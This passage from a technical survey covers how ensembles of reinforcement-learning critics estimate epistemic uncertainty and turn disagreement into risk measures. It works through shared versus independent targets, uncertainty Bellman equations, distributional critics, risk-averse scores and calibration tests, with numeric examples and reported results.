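The first term, BCR, is the average estimate the critics would give without a penalty. C carries the observed rewards over to the next pairs, and B accumulates them along the policy's route. The second term is the penalty. With independent targets, each member's leftovers are added up along the route, and the penalty measures how far these totals differ across the ensemble. With shared targets, the spread across the ensemble is computed at every pair first, and these spreads are then added up along the route.

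In the three-state chain, only one leftover is random, the guess for b in s₃, and it reaches s₂ with a weight of 0.7. Both formulas therefore give a penalty of 0.7 at s₂. They differ when several random leftovers reach the same state. Suppose two uncorrelated leftovers, each with a spread of 1, reach a state with weights of 1. With independent targets, the penalty is the spread of their sum, √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. With shared targets, it is 1 + 1 = 2, which is too cautious.

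Suppose two independent terms, each with a standard deviation of 1, have weights of 1 and −2. With independent targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of their weighted sum, √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, the penalty is 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting it raises the estimate, so the bound meant to be cautious lies above the plain estimate.

Negative weights arise from ordinary extrapolation. A straight line through known values at 0 and 1 gives a prediction at 2 of twice the value at 1, minus the value at 0, so raising the value at 0 lowers the prediction at 2. Neural networks extrapolate, unlike a critic that stores a separate number for every state.

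Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily such cases arise by generating 1,000 random datasets for linear critics. States and actions had 30 dimensions each, each dataset contained five episodes of five steps, and γ was 0.5. They excluded the runs in which training could diverge. In 221 runs, the shared penalty turned into a bonus for at least one next pair. One affected pair out of 25 was enough for a run to count, and so few random transitions in 60 dimensions force a lot of extrapolation. The simulation therefore shows that the fault can arise without a contrived example, but not how often it occurs in realistic tasks. On benchmark mazes, ensembles with shared cautious targets failed completely where those with independent targets succeeded.

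The proof also shows that, under shared targets, the spread is √E[e²] after every round of training, so it does not accumulate. Because all members fit the same targets, their spread is the same as that of an ordinary supervised ensemble on the same inputs, and it measures only myopic uncertainty. If an existing agent's critics were trained with shared targets, using their spread as a measure of risk will miss uncertainty about later states.

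The rewards R appear in BCR but in neither penalty. For a fixed policy, the earlier result that targets do not affect the spread of very wide supervised networks therefore extends to the rewards in TD learning. In practice the rewards still affect the penalties indirectly, because they shape the policy, which determines the next actions in X′.

### Adding up variances

Other methods calculate the uncertainty at each step and pass it back with an equation of its own. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from a Bayesian belief about the environment's rewards and transitions. Each possible environment implies a Q-function for a given policy, so the belief implies a variance for every Q-value. Their equation bounds this variance from above by a quantity u:

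u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)]

The local uncertainty ν(s, a) covers ignorance about the reward and the next state at that step. E averages over the next states and actions the agent expects. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a number by γ multiplies its variance by γ². In the three-state chain, a variance of 1 at s₃ becomes 0.49 at s₂ and 0.24 at s₁, which are the squares of the spreads 0.7 and 0.49.

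The equation uses variances because the standard deviations of independent quantities do not add. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads through H states, where each state gives an independent reward with 1/H of the variance. If the agent has tried each action 100 times and the single reward has a standard deviation of 1, the agent's uncertainty about both values is 0.1. Adding standard deviations along a route of ten states gives 0.32, which is too large by a factor of √10. In their experiment, an agent whose exploration bonus added standard deviations took far longer to find that the single reward was better. A shared cautious target also adds standard deviations, so a long route with many small, independent gaps in knowledge can look much riskier than it is.

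The proof of the upper bound assumes that mean rewards lie within a known range and that the agent never revisits a state within an episode. Replacing each state with a separate copy for every time step satisfies the second condition in theory, but the bound then holds only if the agent's beliefs about the copies are independent.

In a simple example, an agent stays in one state forever and receives the same unknown reward at every step. Its belief about the reward has a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.7. If the reward is 1 higher than expected, it is 1 higher at every step, so the value is 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 higher, and the standard deviation of the value is 3.33. The equation gives u = 1 + 0.49u, so u = 1.96 and the standard deviation is only 1.40, less than half the true figure, even though the equation is supposed to give an upper bound. The result is too low because the equation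 assumes that the errors at different visits are independent. An ensemble gives the correct 3.33 if each member keeps one estimate of the reward and trains on its own targets.

O'Donoghue and colleagues call their version for deep networks a heuristic, because agents in Atari games revisit states and keep changing their policies, and because the method estimates local uncertainty only from the network's last layer. A second output of the same network learns u, which reduces speed by about 10%. In the version that passed uncertainty back over many steps at once, using u for exploration raised the median score across 57 games from 79% of a human expert's to 126%. The mean fell from 689% to 440%, but one game with very high scores dominates it. The team chose the scale of the exploration term by trying several values, so the scores are not evidence that u had the right size.

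### Tightening the bound

Even without revisits, u can be too large. Zhou and colleagues found a tighter bound in 2020, according to *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023). Luis and colleagues then derived an equation whose solution is exactly the variance of the value, assuming that the agent never revisits a state and that its beliefs about transitions from different states are independent.

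In their small example, the agent moves from a first state to a second with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.6, and otherwise gets nothing. The second state is worth either 50 or 40. The agent considers the four combinations equally likely, and there is no discounting. The first state is therefore worth 35, 28, 30 or 24, with a variance of 15.7.

The earlier bound adds two parts. Uncertainty about the probability of reaching the second state contributes 0.05² × 45² = 5.1, where 45 is that state's average value. Uncertainty about the state's value contributes 0.65 × 25 = 16.25, where 0.65 is the expected probability of reaching it and 25 is the variance of its value. The total of 21.3 is about 36% too high because the second part multiplies the variance by 0.65. A 65% chance of reaching a state multiplies its effect on the expected return by 0.65, so the variance should be multiplied by roughly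 0.65², or 0.42.

Luis and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a gap term from the local uncertainty. In the example, the corrected local uncertainty is −0.6. A variance cannot be negative, but this value offsets the excess that arrives from the second state. The gap is zero when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, because every probability is then 0 or 1 and squaring does not change it. The gap is also zero when no epistemic uncertainty remains. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) states the same results for Q-values.

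Neural networks break the independence assumption because what they learn about one state affects others. The exact equation can then produce negative variances, so Luis and colleagues usually replace negative local uncertainties with zero. When the assumptions hold, this replacement makes the result an upper bound again.

Luis and colleagues also compared the equation with plain ensemble variance. For small environments, they sampled a set of possible environments from the agent's belief, solved each for its Q-function, and took the variance across the solutions. In a grid of seven rooms, this variance was larger than the equation's estimate, and an agent that explored with it learned more slowly. They count this in favour of their equation, but the larger variance may be the better measure of uncertainty. With enough samples, the variance across solved environments is the true variance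 under the agent's belief. The seven rooms also let the agent return to the same cells, and the equation can underestimate the variance in such environments, as it does for the agent that stays in one state. The slower learning shows only that the larger estimate was less useful for exploration in that task.

### Repeated updates of a distribution

The uncertainty Bellman equation requires a belief about the environment, but most ensembles of critics have no model of the environment and learn only values. Van der Vaart and colleagues ask whether the training of such ensembles converges. The algorithm fits a distribution over Q-functions to the current targets, uses the fitted distribution to produce new targets, and repeats. Nothing guarantees in advance that this process converges to the same distribution from every starting point. If it does not, the ensemble's spread depends as much on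 the initial distribution as on the data.

An epistemic Bellman operator updates a distribution over Q-functions. It draws a Q-function from the current distribution, applies the ordinary Bellman update, and adds independent random noise to represent the local uncertainty. The distribution of the result is the input to the next round. Van der Vaart and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the distance between any two distributions by at least a constant factor. For any given dataset, the process therefore converges to a single distribution, whatever the starting point.

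For a fixed policy, they also derive the mean and covariance of this limit. Write the ordinary update as Q → AQ + b, where A contains the discounted transition probabilities and b the rewards. If the noise has mean zero and covariance Σε, the mean of the limit is the ordinary solution, and its covariance Σ satisfies

Σ = AΣAᵀ + Σε

The off-diagonal entries of Σ measure how errors in different Q-values vary together. If two actions lead to the same poorly known state, their values are uncertain but rise and fall together, so the uncertainty hardly affects the choice between them. An ensemble can show this if one compares the actions within each member before looking across members, but the spread of each value alone cannot.

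The operator can converge to an incorrect limit. Because it draws new noise in every round, it gives 1.40 for the agent that stays in one state, as the uncertainty Bellman equation does, while the true figure is 3.33. The size of the limit also depends entirely on the noise the designer assumes.

Agents that improve their policy during training can also overestimate values. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one Q-function from the distribution and takes the action with the highest drawn value. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each drawn value is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The higher value is 11 three times out of four, so the agent expects 10.5 on average. TD learning then passes the extra 0.5 back to earlier states. In a small test environment, van der Vaart and colleagues found that the overestimate grew in proportion to the noise, and that it disappeared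 when they chose the action with one draw and evaluated it with another. They conjecture but have not proved that this version also converges.

As an application, they modified PPO, a standard training method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their version replaced the single critic with an ensemble and relaxed the limit where the members agreed on how good an action was. It learned considerably better in several of 16 environments and did not do much worse in the others. This result modestly supports using the spread to judge how far to trust a training signal, which is an easier task than measuring the risk of a decision.

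### One learner in place of an ensemble

Independent targets require separate critics, which slow training. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured training speed on one graphics processor. Four separate critics ran at 0.64 times the speed of a single one, and 64 ran at 0.11 times. An ensemble of 64 "heads", which share everything except the last layer, ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single critic but was unreliable in the harder mazes.

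Zanger and colleagues published a less computationally demanding method, universal value-function uncertainties, at ICLR in 2026. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training data. The copying error is larger on unfamiliar inputs, so it can be used to measure novelty. However, it measures only the novelty of the current input. In the three-state chain, the learner copies the random network perfectly at s₁ and s₂, so the error there is zero even though an untried action lies ahead.

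Zanger and colleagues keep the fixed random network, g, but have the second network, u, learn it indirectly, by TD learning from an invented reward:

r = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a route, every term except the first cancels, so the value function for the invented reward is g itself. If the data cover the policy's whole route, u recovers g. If the route leaves the data, u's values from there on depend on how u was initialized, and the resulting error passes back to earlier states.

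Suppose g is 2 for a in s₁, 1 for a in s₂ and 0.5 for b in s₃, while u starts at −0.5 for b in s₃, an error of −1. The invented reward at s₂ is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so u there becomes 0.65 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0.3 instead of 1, an error of −0.7. The invented reward at s₁ is 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, so u there becomes 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.51 instead of 2, an error of −0.49. Each error is 0.7 times the previous one, the same ratio by which the spreads of independent critics shrink.

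The match is exact in the limit of very wide networks. Zanger and colleagues show that TD training then turns a random starting function f₀ into

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)[Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X)]⁻¹[r + γf₀(X′) − f₀(X)]

The last bracket contains the TD errors before training, and the rest of the formula describes how correcting them changes predictions at other inputs. An ensemble member's deviation from the ensemble mean is a linear function of its random initialization and doesn't depend on the rewards. Substituting the invented reward shows that the error u − g after training depends in the same linear way on u − g before training. Before training, u − g is the difference between two independent random functions, so its variance is twice that of one. Half the expected squared error of u therefore equals the variance of an ensemble trained with independent targets.

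A single pair of networks gives a very noisy estimate of this variance, so the method uses many heads. In the same limit, the average over M heads has exactly the same distribution as the variance measured across M + 1 separate critics. The heads can share their hidden layers because they become independent as the network widens. They may not be independent at ordinary widths, however, since shared layers failed in Ghasemipour's mazes.

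The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset and policy, very small training steps that each use all the data, and a stability condition on the matrix Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X). When that condition fails, TD learning can diverge even without uncertainty estimation. Since u never receives the real rewards, the disagreement it reproduces comes from the transitions, the policy and the networks' random initialization. Like an ensemble, the method cannot detect errors that all the members would share.

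Zanger and colleagues tested the method on a task in which an agent benefits from refusing what it can't do. The agent moves on a grid with a differently coloured door in each wall, and earns a reward of 1 for each time it opens the door of the requested colour. The training data came from a policy that was good at reaching doors in the south and west walls, but followed a fixed random network when the door was in the north or east wall. At the start of each test episode, the agent could refuse four of six colours, and then had to attempt one of the other two. Most combinations of grid and colour occurred in the data, so novelty alone was a poor guide to which colours to refuse. The agent had to recognise that its improved policy would later leave the routes recorded in the data.

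| Method for choosing what to refuse | Average return, smallest grids | Average return, largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with a prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

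The ensembles used randomized prior functions and independent targets. The new method matched the ensemble of 35, with small differences that were within the margins of error. Besides the ordinary critic, it needed one learner and one fixed network, each with 512 heads. Zanger and colleagues report that it used substantially less computation.

Random network distillation did worse than random choice. In its standard form, a second critic learns to sum the novelty errors along a trajectory, but it trains only on transitions in the data, so it is never trained on the error for an untried action. The version "with a prior" adds the local novelty error directly to that critic's output, including for untried actions, and its returns were more than double those of the standard form.

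The results depend only on how each method ranked the six colours, so uncertainty estimates that were all ten times too large would have scored equally well. Zanger and colleagues also tuned the methods on the largest grids, which were one of the settings in the comparison. Within these limits, the test supports the conclusion from the chain example in trained neural networks, since the useful estimates were those that propagated epistemic uncertainty about a later action back to the state where the agent had to decide.

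## Turning disagreement into a measure of risk

The spread across critics is different from the variation in the return, though the two are easy to confuse because they have the same units. Three actions, each with a mean estimate of 10 across the critics, illustrate the difference.

The coin flip, like the old road in the earlier example, returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, and after thousands of tries every critic estimates 10. The disputed return, like the new road, is always the same number, but half the critics estimate 0 and half estimate 20. The shared error is an action that always returns −50, although every critic estimates 10. The spread of the estimates is 10 for the disputed return and 0 for the other two actions, so ordinary critics give the same output for a well-known gamble as for a large loss that none of them predicts.

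The law of total variance relates the spread to the variability of returns. Let G be the return and m a member picked at random, treated as one possible account of the world. Then

Var(G) = E[Var(G | m)] + Var(E[G | m])

The first term averages the members' estimates of the variance due to chance. The second is the variance of their estimates of the mean, which is the spread squared. The coin flip gives 100 + 0 and the disputed return gives 0 + 100. Trying each once would settle the disputed return but leave the coin just as unpredictable.

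If every member makes the same error, predicting a certain return of 10 when the true return is −50, both terms in the law of total variance are zero, yet the squared error is 60² = 3,600. The law still holds because it splits the variance of the ensemble's predicted distribution of returns, which doesn't depend on the true return.

### Critics that predict a range of returns

An ordinary critic outputs only a mean, so it cannot supply the first term of the law. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of returns. One common design has N outputs for each action, each estimating a different quantile. Training uses an asymmetric penalty. For the 0.9 quantile, an output that is too low by 1 receives a penalty of 0.9, and one that is too high by 1 receives a penalty of 0.1, so the output settles where 90% of returns fall below it.

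In unfamiliar states, the range that a single distributional critic predicts is itself a guess. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare several of them. Write yᵢ(m) for member m's estimate of quantile i. Their two measures are

epistemic = average over i of Varₘ(yᵢ)

aleatoric = variance over i of Eₘ(yᵢ)

The epistemic and aleatoric parts provably add up to the total variance of all the members' quantiles. With two quantiles per member, every member outputs (0, 20) for the coin flip, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 100. For the disputed return, half the members output (0, 0) and half output (20, 20), so the epistemic part is 100 and the aleatoric part is 0.

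This split can differ from the one in the law of total variance. Suppose half the members output the quantiles (0, 20) and the other half (10, 10). Every member's mean is 10, so under the law the entire variance of 50 is due to chance. The split by quantiles assigns 25 to each part, because the members disagree about both quantiles. Ordinary critics would show no disagreement, although half the members predict a gamble and the other half a certain return. The epistemic part of Clements and colleagues' split therefore covers ignorance about the whole distribution of returns, including how risky the action is.

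Two networks are enough for a rough estimate. Half the average squared difference between their quantiles estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance of their outputs across quantiles estimates the aleatoric part. Both estimates are right on average if the networks are independent draws from the Bayesian posterior. They become precise with many quantiles only if a network's errors on different quantiles are unrelated. Clements and colleagues note that a network may overestimate all its quantiles, and that if both networks do so, the epistemic estimate will probably be too low. In a toy problem, they found strong correlations between the outputs of a network with only ten units per layer.

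They tested the split on a small grid where a route along a cliff edge has an expected return of 4.8 and a safe route always returns 4. On the edge, wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. Their cautious agent subtracted a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from the mean return and learned to take the safe route. Another agent estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the variance of the learned quantiles alone, which also includes epistemic uncertainty. It took longer to identify the safe route and fell more often over 30 training runs. Both agents used epistemic uncertainty only to vary their actions more, to encourage exploration. Disagreement about an action could therefore make them more likely to try it, which is the opposite of aversion to epistemic risk.

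Both networks trained on the same targets, so the epistemic part measures only "one-step" uncertainty, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2024) measures disagreement by the average distance between members' whole distributions. Its ensemble members also share targets, so the method adds a separate step that passes uncertainty back from later states.

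Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, address a different gap. If all members start out identical and learn identically, they never disagree, however wrong they are. The method therefore also measures how far the members are from the training target, T:

average of (T − yᵢ(m))² = (T − ȳ)² + epistemic + aleatoric

Here ȳ is the mean over all members and quantiles. If the agent takes the shared-error action and receives −50, the new term is 3,600. In TD learning, T also includes the critics' own estimate of later rewards, which may have the same error. The new term can help an agent choose which past experiences to replay, as Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use it, but it cannot show the risk until the agent has tried the action and suffered the loss.

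### Noise that differs between states

The distance to the target also picks up noise. Each outcome of the coin flip is 10 away from the mean, so the new term is 100 on every try, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues compensate by dividing by the aleatoric part. The priority of an experience is

½ log(1 + [(T − ȳ)² + epistemic] / aleatoric)

For the coin flip this is ½ log 2, or about 0.35. For an action with the same error of 10 but an aleatoric variance of only 1, it is ½ log 101, or about 2.31. The agent therefore trains more on the second action, where further training is likely to correct its estimate.

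Simpler measures lack this correction. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors may keep returning to noisy states it already knows well. Disagreement among ordinary critics can have a similar fault, and *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes ensemble estimates as typically containing both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

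A fixed learning rate η is one way for noise to enter the spread between critics, because each noisy target moves a critic's estimate a little and the estimate never settles completely. If the targets are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the estimate levels off at ησ²/(2 − η). For the coin flip with η = 0.1, this is 5.26, so critics that learn from separate samples would keep a spread of about 2.3 however long they trained. A reward with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10 would leave a spread of 0.23, and an agent that compared the two spreads would wrongly treat the coin flip as ten times less well known. The amount of noise in the spread also depends on how the training data reach the critics. If all the critics received the same targets in the same order, the noise would move them together and the spread would disappear.

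Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tested their priority on a choice between five options with the same average reward but different amounts of noise. Standard prioritised replay, which favours experiences with large TD errors, over-sampled the noisy options. The new priority produced more accurate estimates, about as accurate as those from ranking the options by their true error. On 57 Atari games, averaged over three runs, an ensemble of ten distributional heads reached a higher median score with the new priority than with TD errors. These results support the split as a guide to what an agent should learn next, but none of the tests measured whether it predicts bad outcomes.

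### Subtracting the spread or the variance

The most common risk-adjusted score is the lower confidence bound:

mean − k × spread

If the critics were independent draws from a normally distributed belief, setting k to 1.64 would give a lower bound that the expected return exceeds with 95% probability. k has this meaning only if the spread among the critics is the right size. Because the bound is on the expected return, it does not penalize the randomness of the coin flip. Many offline methods instead use the lowest critic's estimate, a related rule with no explicit k.

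The spread treats unusually high and unusually low estimates alike. If nine critics estimate 12 and one estimates −8, the mean is 10 and the spread is 6. If nine estimate 8 and one estimates 28, the mean and spread are the same. The bound is therefore the same too, although only the first set of estimates includes a loss.

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used the variance across Q-networks directly as the risk of an action:

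adjusted Q = Q − λ × variance across heads

Their network had ten heads on top of shared layers, and they set λ to 0.1. They drew on earlier work by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor on learning the variance of the return. For the coin flip, that variance would be 100, while the variance across heads is zero, so the two methods measure different risks even though they use the same name for them.

Variance is in squared units of reward, so the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. For the disputed return, the adjusted value is 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. If a designer divides all rewards by ten, the adjusted value becomes 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. The penalty drops from the whole value to a tenth of it, although the task hasn't changed. A penalty on the standard deviation does not have this problem.

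Pan and colleagues trained a simulated racing car alongside an adversary, a second agent that took one action for every ten of the car's during part of the training. The adversary tried to minimise the car's reward, and in the full method it also sought out actions with high variance. The car received a reward of −2.5 when it was stuck or damaged, far larger in magnitude than the ordinary rewards for progress. The table shows the best average penalty per episode from these events. Values closer to zero are better.

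| Disturbance in training | Variance term | Test: none | Test: random | Test: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | No | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions | Yes | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | No | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary | Yes, in both agents | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When the car was trained with random disturbances, the variance term helped against further random disturbances but made almost no difference against an adversary. The large gain in the last row came from changing both agents at once, so some of it may be due to a more demanding training opponent. At test time the car chose actions by the mean alone, so the variance affected its training but was not used to detect risk while driving. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (2021) describes the method as having good experimental results but no theoretical guarantees.

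### Applying a risk measure twice

SENTINEL, the ensemble method of Eriksson and colleagues, first applies a risk measure to each member's predicted distribution of returns, and then applies a second one across the members' results:

composite risk = Riskₘ(Risk(G | m))

If both risk measures average the worst quarter of outcomes, the coin flip has a composite score of 0, because every member's worst quarter averages 0. The disputed return also scores 0, because the members' scores are 0 and 20 and the worst quarter of those averages 0. The composite score therefore penalises both actions, while the lower confidence bound penalises only the disputed return. The composite score also distinguishes between the two ensembles with a mean of 10 and a spread of 6. If each critic predicts a deterministic return, the ensemble with one estimate of −8 scores 4 and the one with an estimate of 28 scores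 8.

Eriksson and colleagues prove that an additive version, which sums the two risks, is equivalent to replacing the second risk measure with a plain average. The disputed return would then score 10, with no penalty for disagreement. The composite version can be more cautious than its settings suggest, because taking the worst quarter twice can put all the weight on a sixteenth of the total probability. With four equally weighted members, the worst quarter is the lowest one.

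In a simulated highway with ten other vehicles, a four-member ensemble that ignored risk averaged 617 crashes over 20 runs (standard error about 100). The additive version averaged 646 (about 128) and the composite version 341 (about 44), with a slightly higher return than either. The additive version was therefore no better than ignoring risk, but the composite version clearly reduced crashes. The experiment does not show how much of that reduction came from disagreement, because the composite version also responds to chance. SENTINEL also weights its members, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the weighting as penalising those far from the ensemble's average distribution. If only one member predicts a crash, the weighting could discount that warning.

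### Sets of plausible values

The scores so far rate each action separately. A policy that mixes actions also depends on whether their values could be low at the same time. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat each critic's values for all the actions in a state as one vector, q. They build a set U of plausible vectors around the critics' outputs and score a policy π by the worst vector in the set:

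minimum over q in U of Σ π(a) q(a)

They also include a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, which this formula leaves out.

Suppose one critic assigns two actions the values (0, 20), another assigns them (20, 0), and the policy takes each action half the time. A box-shaped set contains every combination of values between 0 and 20. Its worst vector is (0, 0), which gives the policy a score of 0, although neither critic predicts that both actions are bad. Chenreddy and Delage prove that using the box is equivalent to taking the minimum over critics for each action. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the critics' vectors, is here the line segment between them, and every point on it gives the policy a score of 10.

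Their preferred set is an ellipsoid based on the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the critics' values. Substituting its worst vector into the score gives

π·μ − Υ √(πᵀΣπ)

The radius Υ controls how much of the ensemble the set covers. The square root is the standard deviation, across critics, of the policy's average value, so this is again a mean minus a multiple of a spread. But opposite errors in the value estimates for the two actions can now cancel.

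| Task | Data | Box | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 10 × number of states | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim | 1,000 × number of states | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The scores are average returns, with 100 for a reference policy. The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce. In the two smallest tasks, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the ensemble generally matched or outperformed one that covered all of it. Chenreddy and Delage suggest that leaving out extreme critics avoided too much pessimism. The results show better average performance from limited data, but they don't show that disasters became less frequent.

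The method trains all critics on the same cautious target, so their spread has the limits already described for shared targets. Chenreddy and Delage also warn that this training can make the critics converge to a single estimate unless a measure such as early stopping or a fixed prior keeps them apart. If they converged, the set would shrink to a point and the worst case would equal the mean.

### Where the stakes come from

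Some uncertain states are harmless, and some well-known states are deadly. The next table adds one example of each to the original three actions. The last column applies the worst-quarter measure twice, as in SENTINEL, and treats every estimate except the coin flip's as a certain return.

| Action | Critics' mean estimates | Spread | Mean minus one spread | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
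| Coin flip | All 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Disputed return | Half 0, half 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared error (true return −50) | All 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Uncertain but harmless | Half 90, half 110 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Well known and deadly | All −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The harmless action would trigger an alarm based only on the spread, but the deadly one would not. The combined scores rank the two actions correctly only because they include the mean, and no score in the table identifies the shared error.

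A utility function can penalize harmful outcomes directly. Suppose any return below 5 means a crash, which subtracts a further 50. Averaged over the critics' estimates, the disputed return then has a utility of 10 − 25 = −15, while the harmless action still has a utility of 100. The smooth exponential utility described earlier penalizes both equally, by about 4.3 when β = −0.1, because its penalty depends on how far apart the estimates are and not on how high or low they are.

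Another solution is to predict harm separately from reward. Suppose a fast route earns 60 but causes damage worth 50, and a slow route earns 10 and causes none. A critic of the net return values both at 10, but a critic trained only on costs tells them apart. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, train five cost critics and penalise actions on which they disagree. The penalty comes from Bachelier's formula for pricing financial options, which gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. Hou and colleagues set the threshold at the critics' mean cost plus c times their spread σ. The mean then cancels out, leaving

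penalty = σ × [φ(c) − cΦ(−c)]

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With the paper's default c of about 1.79, the bracket is roughly 0.0145, so the penalty is a small constant times the spread. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the formula adds no information about risk beyond the spread. Predicted cost enters the policy's training separately. Demiray, Ceyani and Oguz report that their 2026 method instead combines the mean and spread of the cost critics into one cautious estimate.

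Hou and colleagues state that agreement or disagreement among critics does not prove whether an action is safe. To test whether disagreement responds to missing data, they removed a region from the training data of 15 fixed policies and retrained the critics. In the two comparisons they report, the AUROC for identifying the missing region was 0.168 and 0.099 higher than when they removed the same amount of data in other ways. All five critics share a target, so their disagreement may not reflect gaps in the data further along the route.

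In the main experiment, which comprised 175 training runs across five tasks, none of the six competing methods had both a higher average return and a lower average cost in the worst 5% of episodes than BCPPO. However, BCPPO was better on both measures at the 95% confidence level in only three of the 30 comparisons. The costs were artificial, consisting of a small charge for large actions and a spike when observations became extreme. When Hou and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty, the balance between return and worst-case cost changed, but worst-case cost did not consistently rise.

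The penalty also depends on a controller that tracks average cost and sets a weight that multiplies both the predicted cost and the disagreement penalty. This weight can fall to zero when average cost is within budget. While the weight is zero, the policy trains on reward alone, so even strong disagreement about a rare, severe cost has no effect on what it learns. In one of the five tasks, the weight was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates.

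## Experiments that compare disagreement with known error

Researchers need the true values to test whether the spread of critics' predictions tracks their error. In a simulator, they can estimate a state's value by starting the agent there, running a fixed policy several times and averaging the discounted returns. These averages are called Monte Carlo returns. Such tests are rare. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of agents that predict distributions of returns, cites no earlier audit of deep agents that examined individual states, controlled for statistical error and focused on decisions.

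### Ranking, detection and calibration

Suppose an ensemble's errors in four states are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and its spreads there are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The spread ranks the states correctly by error but is ten times too small.

Correlation shows whether larger spreads go with larger errors. Linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while rank (Spearman) correlation compares only their order. Both equal 1 in this example.

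AUROC measures how well the spread separates unfamiliar states from familiar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has a larger spread than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the spread correlates strongly with error, because critics may extrapolate correctly to some unfamiliar states and be wrong about some familiar ones.

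An ensemble is calibrated if its spread matches the size of its errors. One test divides each error by its spread and takes the root mean square of the ratios, which should be about 1 but is 10 in the example. Another test measures the share of errors that fall within 1.96 spreads, which should be about 95% if errors are normally distributed. Multiplying every spread by ten would correct the calibration in the example without changing the correlation or the AUROC. An ensemble that gave all four states a spread of 4.61 would also pass the root-mean-square test, but its spread could not be used to tell the states apart.

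### Gaps between clusters of data

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of critics. The experiments began with ordinary regression on a known random function, using 150 noisy data points in three tight clusters. The ten networks in an ensemble came to agree in the gaps between the clusters, although their predictions there were inaccurate.

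Adding randomized prior functions made from ordinary neural networks did not solve the problem. These random functions were nearly straight lines over the range of the data. Two points determine a straight line, so when training cancelled the priors at the clusters, it largely cancelled them in the gaps too.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead build each prior from m cosine waves with random frequencies ωᵢ and phases bᵢ:

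g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The designer chooses a length scale ℓ and draws the frequencies from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. Across random draws, the correlation between a prior's values at two inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). For ℓ = 1, this is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Cancelling the prior at one cluster therefore has little effect three units away, where the members disagree again.

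The team also used eight standard regression datasets. They removed the middle third of the data along one input and measured how well the ensemble's spread separated familiar points from removed points with unusually large errors.

| Method (ten members) | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | AUROC, synthetic task | Correlation with error, synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
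| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

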